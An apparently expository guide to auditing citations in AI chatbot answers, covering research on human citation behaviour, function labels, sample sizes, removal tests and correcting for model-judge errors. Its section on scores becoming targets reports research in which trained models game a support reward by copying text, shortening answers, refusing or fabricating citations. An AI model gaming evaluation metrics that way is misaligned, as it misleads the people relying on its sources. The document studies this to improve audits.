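Prabha (1983), in *Some aspects of citation behavior*, interviewed 19 business professors, each about the reference list from one of their own articles. Tang and Safer (2008), in *Author‐rated importance of cited references in biology and psychology publications*, had 99 authors rate the importance of every reference in one of their articles, and summarized the results in Atlas of Science's *Citing in science*. Zhu, Turney and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring academic influence*, asked 40 researchers, most of them computer scientists, to pick out the essential references in 100 of their papers. Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020), in *Status drives how we cite*, ran the largest survey, asking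 9,380 authors about 17,154 references.

| Survey | What authors judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prabha | Whether the source was essential to the article | Less than a third were |
| Tang and Safer | Importance to the article, from 1 to 7 | Average of about 5 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Which references the work would have been impossible without | 322 of 3,143 (10.3%) |
| Teplitskiy and colleagues | Influence on research choices, from 1 to 5 | 54% had minor or very minor influence |

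These results differ so much mainly because the questions were different. Authors can consider a reference important without thinking their work depended on it. The instructions may also have affected the answers. Zhu and colleagues told researchers on their form that most papers rest on one to four essential references, and the researchers then named 3.2 per paper on average.

Teplitskiy and colleagues' scale is the closest to a test of use. Its lowest level means that the "paper would've been very similar without this reference", so the author has to imagine a leave-one-out test. The next level, minor influence, covers a reference that led the author to add a sentence or two to the discussion. A page that added a sentence to an AI answer would clearly count as used, so the 54% is not the share of unused references.

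The share also doesn't represent a typical reference list, because Teplitskiy and colleagues sampled cited papers evenly from least to most cited, which gives rarely cited papers more weight than they have in real lists. Only about 15% of the authors they invited finished the survey.

Authors often cite sources they didn't consult for the paper they were writing. The professors in Prabha's study had consulted 96% of their sources at some time, but only 63% specifically for the article. They cited about a third from what they already knew, much as a model can write from training. In Teplitskiy and colleagues' survey, authors had discovered about 58% of their references before the project or early in it. They found the rest during analysis, drafting or peer review, when a source can no longer change much. References found while drafting scored about one point lower for influence, on the five-point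 scale, than those known before the project began.

### What predicted the authors' answers

A citation's function was related to its rated importance. Authors in Tang and Safer's study gave general background as the main reason for 37% of citations, conceptual ideas for 31%, and methods or data for 24%. They rated background references as less important than the other two kinds. In *The Psychology of Referencing in Psychology Journal Articles*, a 2009 companion paper on 49 psychologists, participants also gave lower ratings to references cited for limitations or future research.

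Authors often broke this pattern by rating their own earlier work as very important even when they had cited it once, in the introduction, as general background. More importantly for an audit, the same person supplied both the reason and the rating, and someone who has just described a reference as background is unlikely to call it indispensable. An outside labeller has only the text and may not recover the author's reason.

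Willett (2013), in *Readers' Perceptions of Authors' Citation Behaviour*, tested whether readers can tell why an author cited a source. For each of ten information science articles, the author chose ten important citations and gave a reason for each from a list of 18. Twenty-four readers from the same university department then chose reasons for the same citations, which gave 45 comparisons between an author and a reader. On average, the reader chose the same reason as the author for about two citations in ten. Merging the 18 reasons into ten groups raised this to 2.8, and allowing second choices with the original list raised it to 4.3.

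Willett concludes that readers' labels are a poor substitute for authors' reasons. The main cause may be that a list of 18 overlapping reasons is too hard to apply consistently, rather than that authors' motives are hidden. For one article with six readers, pairs of readers also agreed with each other on only about two citations in ten.

Pride and Knoth (2020), in *An Authoritative Approach to Citation Classification*, are more optimistic. They had 883 authors label 11,233 of their own citations using six categories. The share of citations in each category correlated at 0.93 with the shares from Jurgens and colleagues' outside labellers. But the two groups labelled different papers, so the comparison can't show whether an author and an outsider would label the same citation alike. In Willett's study, authors and readers chose each reason about equally often overall but disagreed on most individual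 citations.

In Pride and Knoth's study, authors labelling their own citations were about twice as likely as outside labellers to call a citation motivation or extension. Pride and Knoth suggest that only an author can know whether a citation served one of these functions. The difference could also reflect the fields covered, because the outsiders labelled computational linguistics papers while the authors came from many fields, the largest being psychology and medicine.

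The best evidence on how function relates to influence may come from comparing labels that already exist. The same 883 authors also labelled each citation as influential or incidental, and 4,000 of their citations are in the public dataset *ACT2*. The paper that introduced the dataset plots function and influence separately against the number of times a paper mentions the source, but not against each other. Anyone with the data could quickly tabulate function against influence, though the result would still rely on authors' labels rather than outsiders'.

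The number of times a paper mentions a source predicts the source's influence on it better than the words around those mentions do. Zhu and colleagues trained software to predict which references authors had called essential. Random guessing gave an F1 of 0.10, using the source's citation count across the whole literature gave 0.12, and using only the number of mentions in the paper gave 0.35. Positive, negative and emotional words near the citation were almost useless, with correlations of 0.06 or less. The best combination of features reached only 0.42, and authors had not called more than half of the references it picked essential. In 2017, Pride and Knoth also found that the number of mentions was highly predictive, and that many other features in the literature were not particularly predictive.

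A highly cited source is two to three times as likely as a rarely cited one to have had a major influence on the paper that cites it. In Teplitskiy and colleagues' survey, the estimated chance of major influence was 6.2% for a source cited once, 15.6% for one cited 1,000 times and 20.6% for one cited 10,000 times. Even among the most cited sources, about four in five references had no major influence on the authors who cited them.

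All of this depends on authors judging themselves correctly. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that authors may call a respected paper influential out of obligation, or fail to notice or admit an influence. Teplitskiy and colleagues found that quality ratings, at least, are easy to change. When they showed a random 15% of respondents each paper's citation count, those respondents gave lower quality ratings to papers in the less-cited half, even though they had already chosen to cite them.

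### Quotation errors by type of citation

Studies of quotation errors could show whether a citation's function predicts support, but they tend to group the errors in other ways. Baethge and Jergas compared errors by medical specialty and journal, not by citation function. They found similar total error rates in surgical and non-surgical fields, and slightly fewer errors in journals with a higher impact factor.

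*Incorrect Citations Give Unfair Credit to Review Authors in Ecology Journals* looked at one type of source instead, the review article. Of 334 citations to reviews, 63% were correct, 15% misinterpreted the review, and 22% credited the review with something that it attributes to another paper. These shares may help someone audit citations to reviews, but a review can serve as evidence or as background.

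Sarol, Ming and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications*, give indirect evidence that a source's influence on a paper doesn't ensure that the paper cites it accurately. They checked 3,063 citations to 100 highly cited biomedical articles. They chose citing papers that mentioned the article several times, which they took as a sign of its significance. These sources were influential by the measure that best predicted authors' ratings, yet 39% of the citations had errors.

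That rate isn't comparable with Baethge and Jergas's 17%, partly because Sarol and colleagues also counted citations that leave unclear what the author took from the source. They had no comparison group of sources mentioned only once, so influential sources may still produce fewer errors than others. They also note that most citation analysis needs only the citing paper, while checking accuracy needs both documents, which may be why so few researchers have measured function and support together.

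### Why the human pattern may not carry over

There is even less direct evidence for AI answers. Zhao and colleagues measured both function and citation precision in AI-written reports, but the models labelled their own citations. Liu and colleagues had an outside judge label function, but checked only whether the cited works existed.

An AI answer's background sources may have influenced it more than its evidence sources, although the surveys might suggest the opposite. A chatbot that has to say whether a museum opens on Mondays will write something about Mondays whatever pages it reads, but it has no such reason to mention a flour mill as background unless one of the pages did. Removing the page behind the flour mill statement could therefore change the answer more than removing the page cited as evidence about Mondays.

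Either evidence or background citations could also be better supported. Developers may have focused training on a model's main claims, which would favour evidence citations. But background facts are often common knowledge that many pages confirm, such as the title of the novel in the answer about Gabby's coma.

Repeated mentions are probably a poor substitute for citation-function labels. A human author who cites a source in both the methods and the discussion has usually used it. But a chatbot may repeat a link because its instructions require a citation after every sentence, and a short answer may have room to cite each source only once.

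### The case for labelling anyway

Function labels can be useful even if they don't predict support or use, because the auditor can use them to identify each source's role in the answer. The table gives a standard for each label on the sheet.

| Label | What the source must do |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Entail the statement |
| Method | Contain the procedure, definition or number that the answer credits to it |
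| Background | Entail the statement if it makes a factual claim, or be on topic if the answer only suggests further reading |
| Criticism | Contain the view that the answer disputes |
| No role | Nothing, since there is no statement to support |

In the Mont Blanc example, the answer cites an old guidebook only to say that its figure for the height is out of date. The citation is correct by the standard for criticism, because the guidebook contains the figure that the answer disputes. The claim that the figure is out of date needs a different source. Without a label marking the citation as criticism, a model judge that compares the guidebook with the answer's own height will report a contradiction and count the citation as a failure.

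Sources in the background row should still support any factual statement they are cited for. If an answer says that climbers first reached the summit in 1786, the cited source should show that this is true. Failing to do so is less serious for a background citation, but it is still a failure. A page that the answer recommends for further reading only has to be relevant.

Labels also help an auditor who can't check every citation. Suppose a report has 100 citations, 30 of which are evidence, and that a fifth of the evidence citations and a fifth of the others lack support. Six of the 20 failures affect the report's main claims. An auditor who checks 30 citations at random will find about two of those six on average, while one who checks the 30 evidence citations will find all six. The labels roughly triple the number of serious failures found, even though function doesn't predict support in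 this example. If the labeller had mistaken a fifth of the evidence citations for background, the auditor would still find about five.

### The case against

The strongest reason to distrust the label is that the labeller bases it on the model's own wording. "The museum is closed on Mondays", with a link, could become "The museum's own records confirm that it is closed on Mondays", with the same link. The second version sounds much more like evidence, but the page and its effect on the model are the same. A developer could produce this change across millions of answers with one line of instructions, and training on users' ratings could also produce it.

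In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, authors' wording revealed little, even though human authors, unlike an AI, are accountable for what they write. An auditor should therefore expect to learn nothing from phrases such as "a landmark study found" in an AI answer.

This problem affects only part of the sheet. A statement counts as evidence if it answers the user's question, so the closing day is evidence even if the model introduces it with "incidentally". The model's wording can more easily influence the choice between background and criticism, or make an ordinary link look like a method. For these labels, the auditor should ask what the answer would lose without the statement and ignore how the answer introduces the source.

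A second objection is that a label can't recover a model's reason for citing a source, because the model has no stable reason. An author can at least try to remember why they included a reference. A model asked to explain a citation only generates new text, and it can cite different sources when run again on the same input. Its citations do have causes, which removal tests can sometimes find, but the finished sentence is poor evidence of what they were.

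This objection rules out using labels as evidence that the AI used a source, but it barely affects their other purpose, which is to identify what a source has to prove. That depends on what the answer tells the reader, which can be read from the text whether or not anyone had a reason for writing it.

### A study that would settle it

Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether labels also predict support. They would collect answers from a chatbot and randomly select one evidence citation and one background citation from each. Two people would label the citations' functions from the question and answer alone. Two others would see only the cited statement, any context needed to understand it, and the full source, and would decide whether the source fully supports the statement. The main outcome would be the difference in the rate of full support between evidence and background citations.

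The number of citations needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the true support rates. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that does. For rates of 60% and 80%, n is 7.84 × 0.40 / 0.04, or about 80. The second row of the table accounts for labelling errors, which mix the groups and shrink the observed difference from 20 percentage points to 14.

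| True support rates | Wrong labels in each group | Citations per group |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 80% | None | about 80 |
| 60% and 80% | 15% | about 165 |
| 70% and 80% | None | about 290 |

Given how often people disagree about function, 165 is a more realistic minimum than 80.

Taking more citations from each answer saves less work than it seems, because citations in the same answer tend to succeed or fail together. A cautious correction multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of citations per group from each answer and r is the correlation between them. With four citations and a correlation of 0.2, the required sample rises from 80 to 128.

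A small study that found no difference would prove little, because with 80 citations per group, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 percentage points either way. The researchers should also compare the labels with information that is easier to collect, such as whether the statement contains a number or what kind of website is cited. If that information predicts support equally well, they don't need to label functions for this purpose.

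Testing use requires a system that the researchers can rerun. For each citation, they would remove the cited page and every other page that supports the statement, run the model ten times, and count how often the statement still appears. As controls, they would do ten runs for each answer on the full input and ten with an unrelated page removed. For 80 answers with two citations each, that makes 3,200 runs. Ten runs are too few to judge a single source reliably, so they would measure the average drop in how often the statement appears for each group.

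The researchers should run the study separately on a system that cites while it writes and on one that adds links afterwards, because the two kinds of citation relate so differently to whether the system used the source.

If 80% of evidence citations and 60% of background citations supported their claims, an auditor could use a citation's function to better estimate whether it supports its claim, but one in five of the main claims would still have a source that doesn't fully support it. The auditor would have to open the sources to find out which ones.

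## Running a complete audit, with a worked example

Few auditors have time to open every source, so they have to choose which answers to collect and which citations to check.

### Collecting the answers

The auditor first defines which answers the result will cover by writing down the product, the model and its settings, the kind of question, the country and the dates. For example, "answers that ChatGPT's free version gave to health questions in Britain in November 2026" is precise enough to sample, while "ChatGPT's citations" is too vague.

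The choice of questions matters a lot. Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026), in *Ask Again*, put 200 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, 50 times each for two countries, and measured how well the lists in the answers agreed from run to run. About two thirds of the variance in agreement lay between individual questions, while topic, engine and country together explained less than 5%. The researchers' own questions also got steadier answers than questions from existing datasets. The study didn't measure support, but an auditor who invents tidy questions could easily get better citations than ordinary users do. Real questions are safer, such as those that Kakimov, Tan and colleagues (2026) took from a collection of web searches for *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries*.

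The auditor should also record which model wrote each answer, because a product can switch models without notice. In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two sessions on ChatGPT's website fell back to another model after 14 and 16 successful runs.

### The order of work

1. Collect the answers, and save a copy of every cited page on the same day.
2. Label the function of every citation from the question and answer alone, using the five-label sheet. Two people label a sample independently.
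3. Draw the citations to check separately from each label, taking at most one per label from each answer.
4. Check that each source exists.
5. Decide whether it meets the standard that its label sets.
6. For evidence statements, open the other cited sources too, and mark copies and irrelevant pages.
7. If the model's input can be changed, run removal tests on a subset.

Labelling a citation takes little effort, so the auditor can label 1,000 citations and open the sources for 200. Sampling those 200 by label ensures that enough of them are evidence citations, but the auditor must then weight each label's support rate by how common the label is to get the overall rate. Suppose 30% of a system's citations are evidence, and 60% of those have support, compared with 90% of the rest. The overall rate is 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 90% = 81%. Without the weighting, a sample in which half the citations are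 evidence would give 75%.

Step 4 requires a database or a browser rather than a model's answer. *GhostCite* (2026) gave 13 models 100 references, half of them valid, and asked which were valid. Even with online search, the models averaged 38% accuracy, which is worse than guessing. Newer models may well do better, but a lookup leaves a record that someone else can check.

The removal tests come last because they require many runs and because the support verdicts determine which pages to remove together. Testing 40 statements takes 1,200 runs per system, since each statement needs ten runs with the full input, ten without the supporting pages, and ten without an unrelated page.

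### Auditing a closed product

The first six steps work on any product that shows its answers and links. Running the seventh, the removal test, through the developer's programming interface (API) gives more control over the input, but it tests the API and may reveal little about the website. Jiang and colleagues ran 80 queries 20 times each on both ChatGPT's website and OpenAI's API. All the pages that the API exposed, combined with up to five pages of Google results, included only 26% to 28% of the web addresses the website had cited and about half of the cited hostnames.

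Outsiders can sometimes see more than the finished answer. Jiang and colleagues got a list of the pages ChatGPT's searches returned by reading the data stream its website sends to the browser. Such a list has the same limits as the logs described earlier.

If the product accepts uploaded files, the auditor can also switch off web search, upload the cited pages, and then remove or alter them. This tests the actual product, although it may handle uploads differently from search results. If none of this is possible, the auditor should enter "not tested" in the column for use rather than guess from how well the page matches the answer.

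### Two systems with the same score

All the numbers in this example are invented. An auditor checks 200 citations from each of two systems, Heron and Finch, one from each answer. The mix of labels in the sample matches the mix in each system's answers, so the auditor doesn't need to weight the totals. The auditor leaves out citations with no role. The table shows how many citations met the standard for their label, with 95% intervals calculated by Wilson's method, which works better than the usual formula for small samples and rates near 100%.

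| Label | Heron | Finch |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 76 of 80 = 95% (88% to 98%) | 50 of 80 = 63% (52% to 72%) |
| Method | 19 of 20 = 95% (76% to 99%) | 16 of 20 = 80% (58% to 92%) |
| Background | 56 of 90 = 62% (52% to 72%) | 85 of 90 = 94% (88% to 98%) |
| Criticism | 9 of 10 = 90% (60% to 98%) | 9 of 10 = 90% (60% to 98%) |
| All | 160 of 200 = 80% (74% to 85%) | 160 of 200 = 80% (74% to 85%) |

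The systems tie on the overall rate. Heron leads by about 32 percentage points on evidence citations, with an interval of roughly 20 to 44, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap. The method and criticism rows contain too few citations to tell the systems apart.

Someone who wants an answer they can act on should prefer Heron. More than a third of the links behind Finch's main claims don't prove them, and its good record on background makes that harder to notice. A student collecting background for an essay might reasonably prefer Finch.

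The auditor then marks copies and runs removal tests on 40 evidence statements from each system.

| Invented result | Heron | Finch |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence citations that only repeat another cited source | 38 of 80 | 6 of 80 |
| Runs in which the statement appears after removal of an unrelated page | 95% | 90% |
| Runs in which it appears after removal of the cited page and all other supporting pages | 88% | 30% |

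Heron mostly answers from its training and then finds pages that match, often several copies of the same one. That is fine for the height of a mountain but risky for train times, which change. Heron's developer should check the background links, drop the copies, and test whether the model follows a page that contradicts its training. Finch relies on the pages it cites but makes claims that go beyond them, so its developer should work on how the model reads sources and words its conclusions.

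### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

Suppose a model judge had checked the evidence citations instead of a person. It makes two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of supported citations that it accepts, and its specificity is the share of unsupported citations that it rejects. The rate it reports mixes correct and mistaken acceptances:

measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

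Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend solving this for the true rate, a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%, and accepts 67% of 1,000 evidence citations from Finch. The corrected rate is (0.67 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.47 / 0.75, or 63%. If it accepts 91% of Heron's, the corrected rate is 0.71 / 0.75, or 95%.

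The judge therefore overstated Finch's evidence rate and understated Heron's, shrinking the gap between them from 32 points to 24. With these error rates, it overstates any true rate below 80% and understates any above. At exactly 80%, the two kinds of mistake cancel out. Both systems' overall rates would look right, so comparing the judge's total with a person's would not reveal that the evidence rates were wrong.

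The correction also makes the result less certain, because the judge's error rates are estimates. If people had labelled 100 supported and 100 unsupported citations to measure those rates, Lee and colleagues' formula would give Finch an interval of 56% to 70%. An auditor who ignored the judge's mistakes would report 64% to 70%, which excludes the 63% that people found.

Real judges can be far off in either direction. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares a model grader with people on legal answers, not citations. Of all the answers, the grader rejected 10.8% that people accepted and accepted 0.9% that people rejected. It therefore marked 62.1% of answers correct, while people marked 72.0% correct.

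The sample used to measure error rates needs as much care as the main one. For *GANDR* (2026), two law-trained annotators tested a tool that flags poorly supported legal claims by checking 37 claims from each of its verdict categories. The tool had flagged 87.5% of the claims the annotators questioned. Sampling each category equally provides enough rare cases but overrepresents them, so the 87.5% needs reweighting before it applies to ordinary answers. The annotators also saw only the claims the tool had extracted, so they couldn't notice any it had dropped.

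Error rates measured on one system may not hold for another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models on biology questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Applying the same correction to both models widened that gap to 33 points. The judge was hardly better than chance on Gemma's answers and noticeably better on Qwen's, so a shared correction amplified the error.

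An auditor comparing Heron with Finch therefore needs human labels for both, preferably with evidence and background labelled separately. When both systems had labels, Fiedler found another method more reliable. It takes the rate people found in the labelled sample and adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the judge's rates on the full set and on that sample. On the biology questions, this method correctly identified which system led, but it estimated a lead of about 14 points instead of 4.8.

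Error rates also apply only to the prompt and judge version tested. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), showing models the cited page raised their recall but also raised their false positive rate by 1.0 to 24.7 percentage points. To detect version changes, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had every judge score the same 12 essays at the start of data collection, at the day boundary and at the end. One provider withdrew its model partway through, which was obvious without this check, but the check can reveal an unannounced update.

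### Which way each mistake pushes the result

| Problem | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Labellers confuse evidence with background | Moves the two support rates closer together |
| The auditor counts blocked or paywalled pages as unsupported | Support looks too low |
| A page has changed since the answer | Support usually looks too low |
| The checker sees only part of the page | Support looks too low |
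| The judge accepts overstatements | Support looks too high, especially for a weak system |
| Statements or answers without citations drop out | The system looks better sourced than it is |
| The auditor runs each question once | No consistent direction, but the result describes one draw |
| Several citations come from the same answer | No consistent direction, but the interval is too narrow |

The first problem would hide much of the difference between Heron and Finch. If a fifth of the citations labelled evidence were really background, Finch's evidence rate would rise from 63% to about 69% and Heron's would fall from 95% to about 88%, shrinking the gap from 32 points to about 20. Because bad labels make the systems look more alike in this example, an audit with low agreement that still finds a large difference is more convincing than one that finds none.

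For pages nobody could open, the auditor can report a range. If ten of Finch's 30 failures were paywalled pages, its evidence rate would lie between 50 of 80 (63%) and 60 of 80 (75%). Leaving the ten out would give 50 of 70 (71%), which is right only if paywalled pages support their statements as often as the others do. That seems doubtful when many of them are journal articles.

Saving pages on the day mostly solves the problem of later changes. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026) also computed a checksum, a short code derived from a page's text, during each round of answer collection. An identical code shows that the extracted text hasn't changed, but a person has to check any page whose code differs, because the only change may be a new timestamp or advertisement.

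The checking tools can also get worse during an audit. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) used a judge with web search, but the searches worked less well for part of the study. The judge then failed to confirm works that existed, so Naboulsi treats the fabrication rates from that period as upper bounds. Telling readers the direction of an error is more useful than giving a single accuracy figure.

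Missing citations are the easiest failure to overlook because an audit that starts from a list of citations won't include them. *L-MARS* (2025), an audit of a legal research system, found that 37% of claims had no citation and 36% had a citation that didn't support them. An audit can also miss whole answers. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) compared sources across four search engines and had to discard every run without a citation, which left 75.4% of all runs but only 42.2% of ChatGPT's. That made sense for comparing sources, but a support audit that did the same would leave out the answers that gave readers no sources to check.

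The auditor should therefore count the statements that answer the user's question but have no citation, and report them beside the support rate.

### Different sources on every run

A chatbot will probably cite different pages if you ask it the same question twice. Overlap here means the number of sources that appear in both runs, divided by the number of distinct sources across the two.

Sielinski sent 200 queries on each of three consumer topics to three systems on nine consecutive days. The median overlap in cited websites was about 0.30 for Gemini, 0.33 to 0.40 for OpenAI's SearchGPT and 0.50 for Perplexity. Citation shares also varied between samples taken ten minutes apart, when few pages could have changed. Jiang and colleagues found an overlap of about 0.30 in the exact pages ChatGPT retrieved. Over 20 runs, 41% to 45% of the pages appeared only once.

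Some systems and questions give much steadier results. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) found that Reddit Answers retrieved identical sources in 41.8% of repeated pairs for large communities. When the sources matched, 89.6% of the pairs had nearly identical text, so most of the variation came from retrieval. In two collections of reports from Asta, 34.2% to 95.5% of the first report's references reappeared in the second, depending on the query, according to *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System*.

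Retrieval doesn't explain all the differences between answers. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that two ChatGPT answers could use the same search query and cite exactly the same websites, yet list different items or order them differently.

These studies measured which sources appear, not whether they support the statements. The support rate may be steadier than the list of pages, because one supporting page can replace another. An auditor can test this by running 20 or 30 of the questions five times each and comparing the support rates across runs. For the main sample, new questions are a better use of time than reruns, since answers to the same question tend to get similar results.

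The auditor should also fix the sample size in advance. Sielinski found that the interval for SearchGPT sometimes narrowed and then widened again as more queries came in. An auditor who stopped at a narrow point would have overstated the precision. Rerunning a question until the answer looks typical is worse, because the auditor's idea of "typical" then decides the result.

### When the score becomes a target

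A developer can raise a support rate by making the model read its sources better, but it is often easier to raise it by making the model claim less.

In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model for the share of its sentences that a checker found supported by the retrieved passages. They also tried two common safeguards, a penalty for drifting from the original model and a penalty for copying. In the table, an empty sentence is one that the question alone is enough to support, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

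| Training | Support score | Copied words | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Expected short answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward for support | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| Reward and drift penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| Reward and copying penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

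With the reward alone, the score became almost perfect while the answers shrank to about a sentence, mostly copied. Each penalty reduced the copying but produced more empty sentences and refusals. The reward didn't involve citation markers, but an audit's support rate has the same weakness. It falls when a model makes a risky claim but not when the model leaves out a useful one.

Pham and colleagues avoided much of this with a better reward, which gave credit only to sentences that the model wrote itself, that added information beyond the question, and that the passages supported. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, the median error rate of self-written sentences fell by 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%.

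Evidence on rewards for citations themselves is more mixed. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) describes verbatim copying to raise citation precision as a form of reward hacking, and uses scoring rules that can penalize it. But continuing one training run with and without the citation reward produced similar performance. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) reports that rewarding complete chains of correctly cited evidence discouraged shortcuts, compared with rewarding only the final answer. Whether citation rewards backfire therefore depends on what else the reward requires.

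The citation reward in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) gives an uncited claim full marks for precision, because the claim has no irrelevant citations. A separate part of the score depends on whether the claim needed a citation, so a model gains by leaving citations off only where the judge is lenient about which claims need them.

A score that counts citations without checking them creates an incentive to fabricate them. Naboulsi asked 12 open models for answers with and without a request for citations. In models trained to follow instructions, the request raised the share of answers with a fabricated or misused citation from 34% to 74%. In the untrained base models, which rarely cited anything, the share fell from 9% to 1%. A scorer trained only on surface features of citations rated the instruction-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more. Naboulsi does not claim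 that rewards caused the fabrication, since a model that just follows a request for sources might behave the same way.

Nobody seems to have trained a model on function labels yet, but Finch's numbers show how such training could raise the evidence rate without adding any supported claims. Its developer could delete the 30 evidence claims that lack support, which would raise the evidence rate from 63% to 100%. The developer could also teach Finch to present those claims as asides. If labellers mistook them for background, the evidence rate would again be 100%, the background rate would fall to 85 of 120 (71%), and the overall rate would stay at 80%.

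The auditor can guard against this by reporting the number of supported evidence statements per answer, which stays the same under both tricks. Before anyone sees the answers, the auditor can also list the points a good answer must contain, which exposes omissions and helps labellers recognize a main claim presented as an aside. Developers could also reward the use of evidence directly. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) describes a reward that depends partly on how the model responds when its evidence changes, which is much harder to earn by rewording.

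### What the audit report should state

Existing standards for evaluating language models cover much of what a reader needs. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), written for software engineering, requires confidence intervals, the number of runs, the sampling procedure and the model version, and advises giving the date and time. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), on screening research papers, asks for the full table of a model's verdicts against the correct ones, and for a rule on outputs that nobody can classify. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) recommends a judge from a different model family than the system under test. For a citation audit, the report should give:

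- the product, model version, settings, country and dates, and whether the answers came from the website or an API
- where the questions came from, how many there were, and how many times the auditor ran each one
- the coding sheet, who applied it, and their agreement on each label before discussion
- how the auditor drew the citations, and the weights behind any overall rate
- the counts of full, partial and no support for each label, with intervals
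- how many sources didn't exist, and how many the auditor couldn't open
- how many statements and whole answers had no citation, and how many supported evidence statements an average answer contained
- how much of each source the checker read, and whether sources could support a statement jointly
- the judge's version and prompt, its sensitivity and specificity for each system, and the rates before and after correction
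- the number of copied sources, and how the auditor decided that two pages shared an origin
- which removal tests the auditor ran, on how many statements, with what controls, or that use was not tested
- any change to the plan after the auditor had seen results

The last item matters most when the auditor has a stake in the result. Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and analyses before querying any model and published every departure from them, including corrections that went against the preferred interpretation. A second auditor who also has the saved answers and pages could repeat the whole check on the same material, even after the product has changed.
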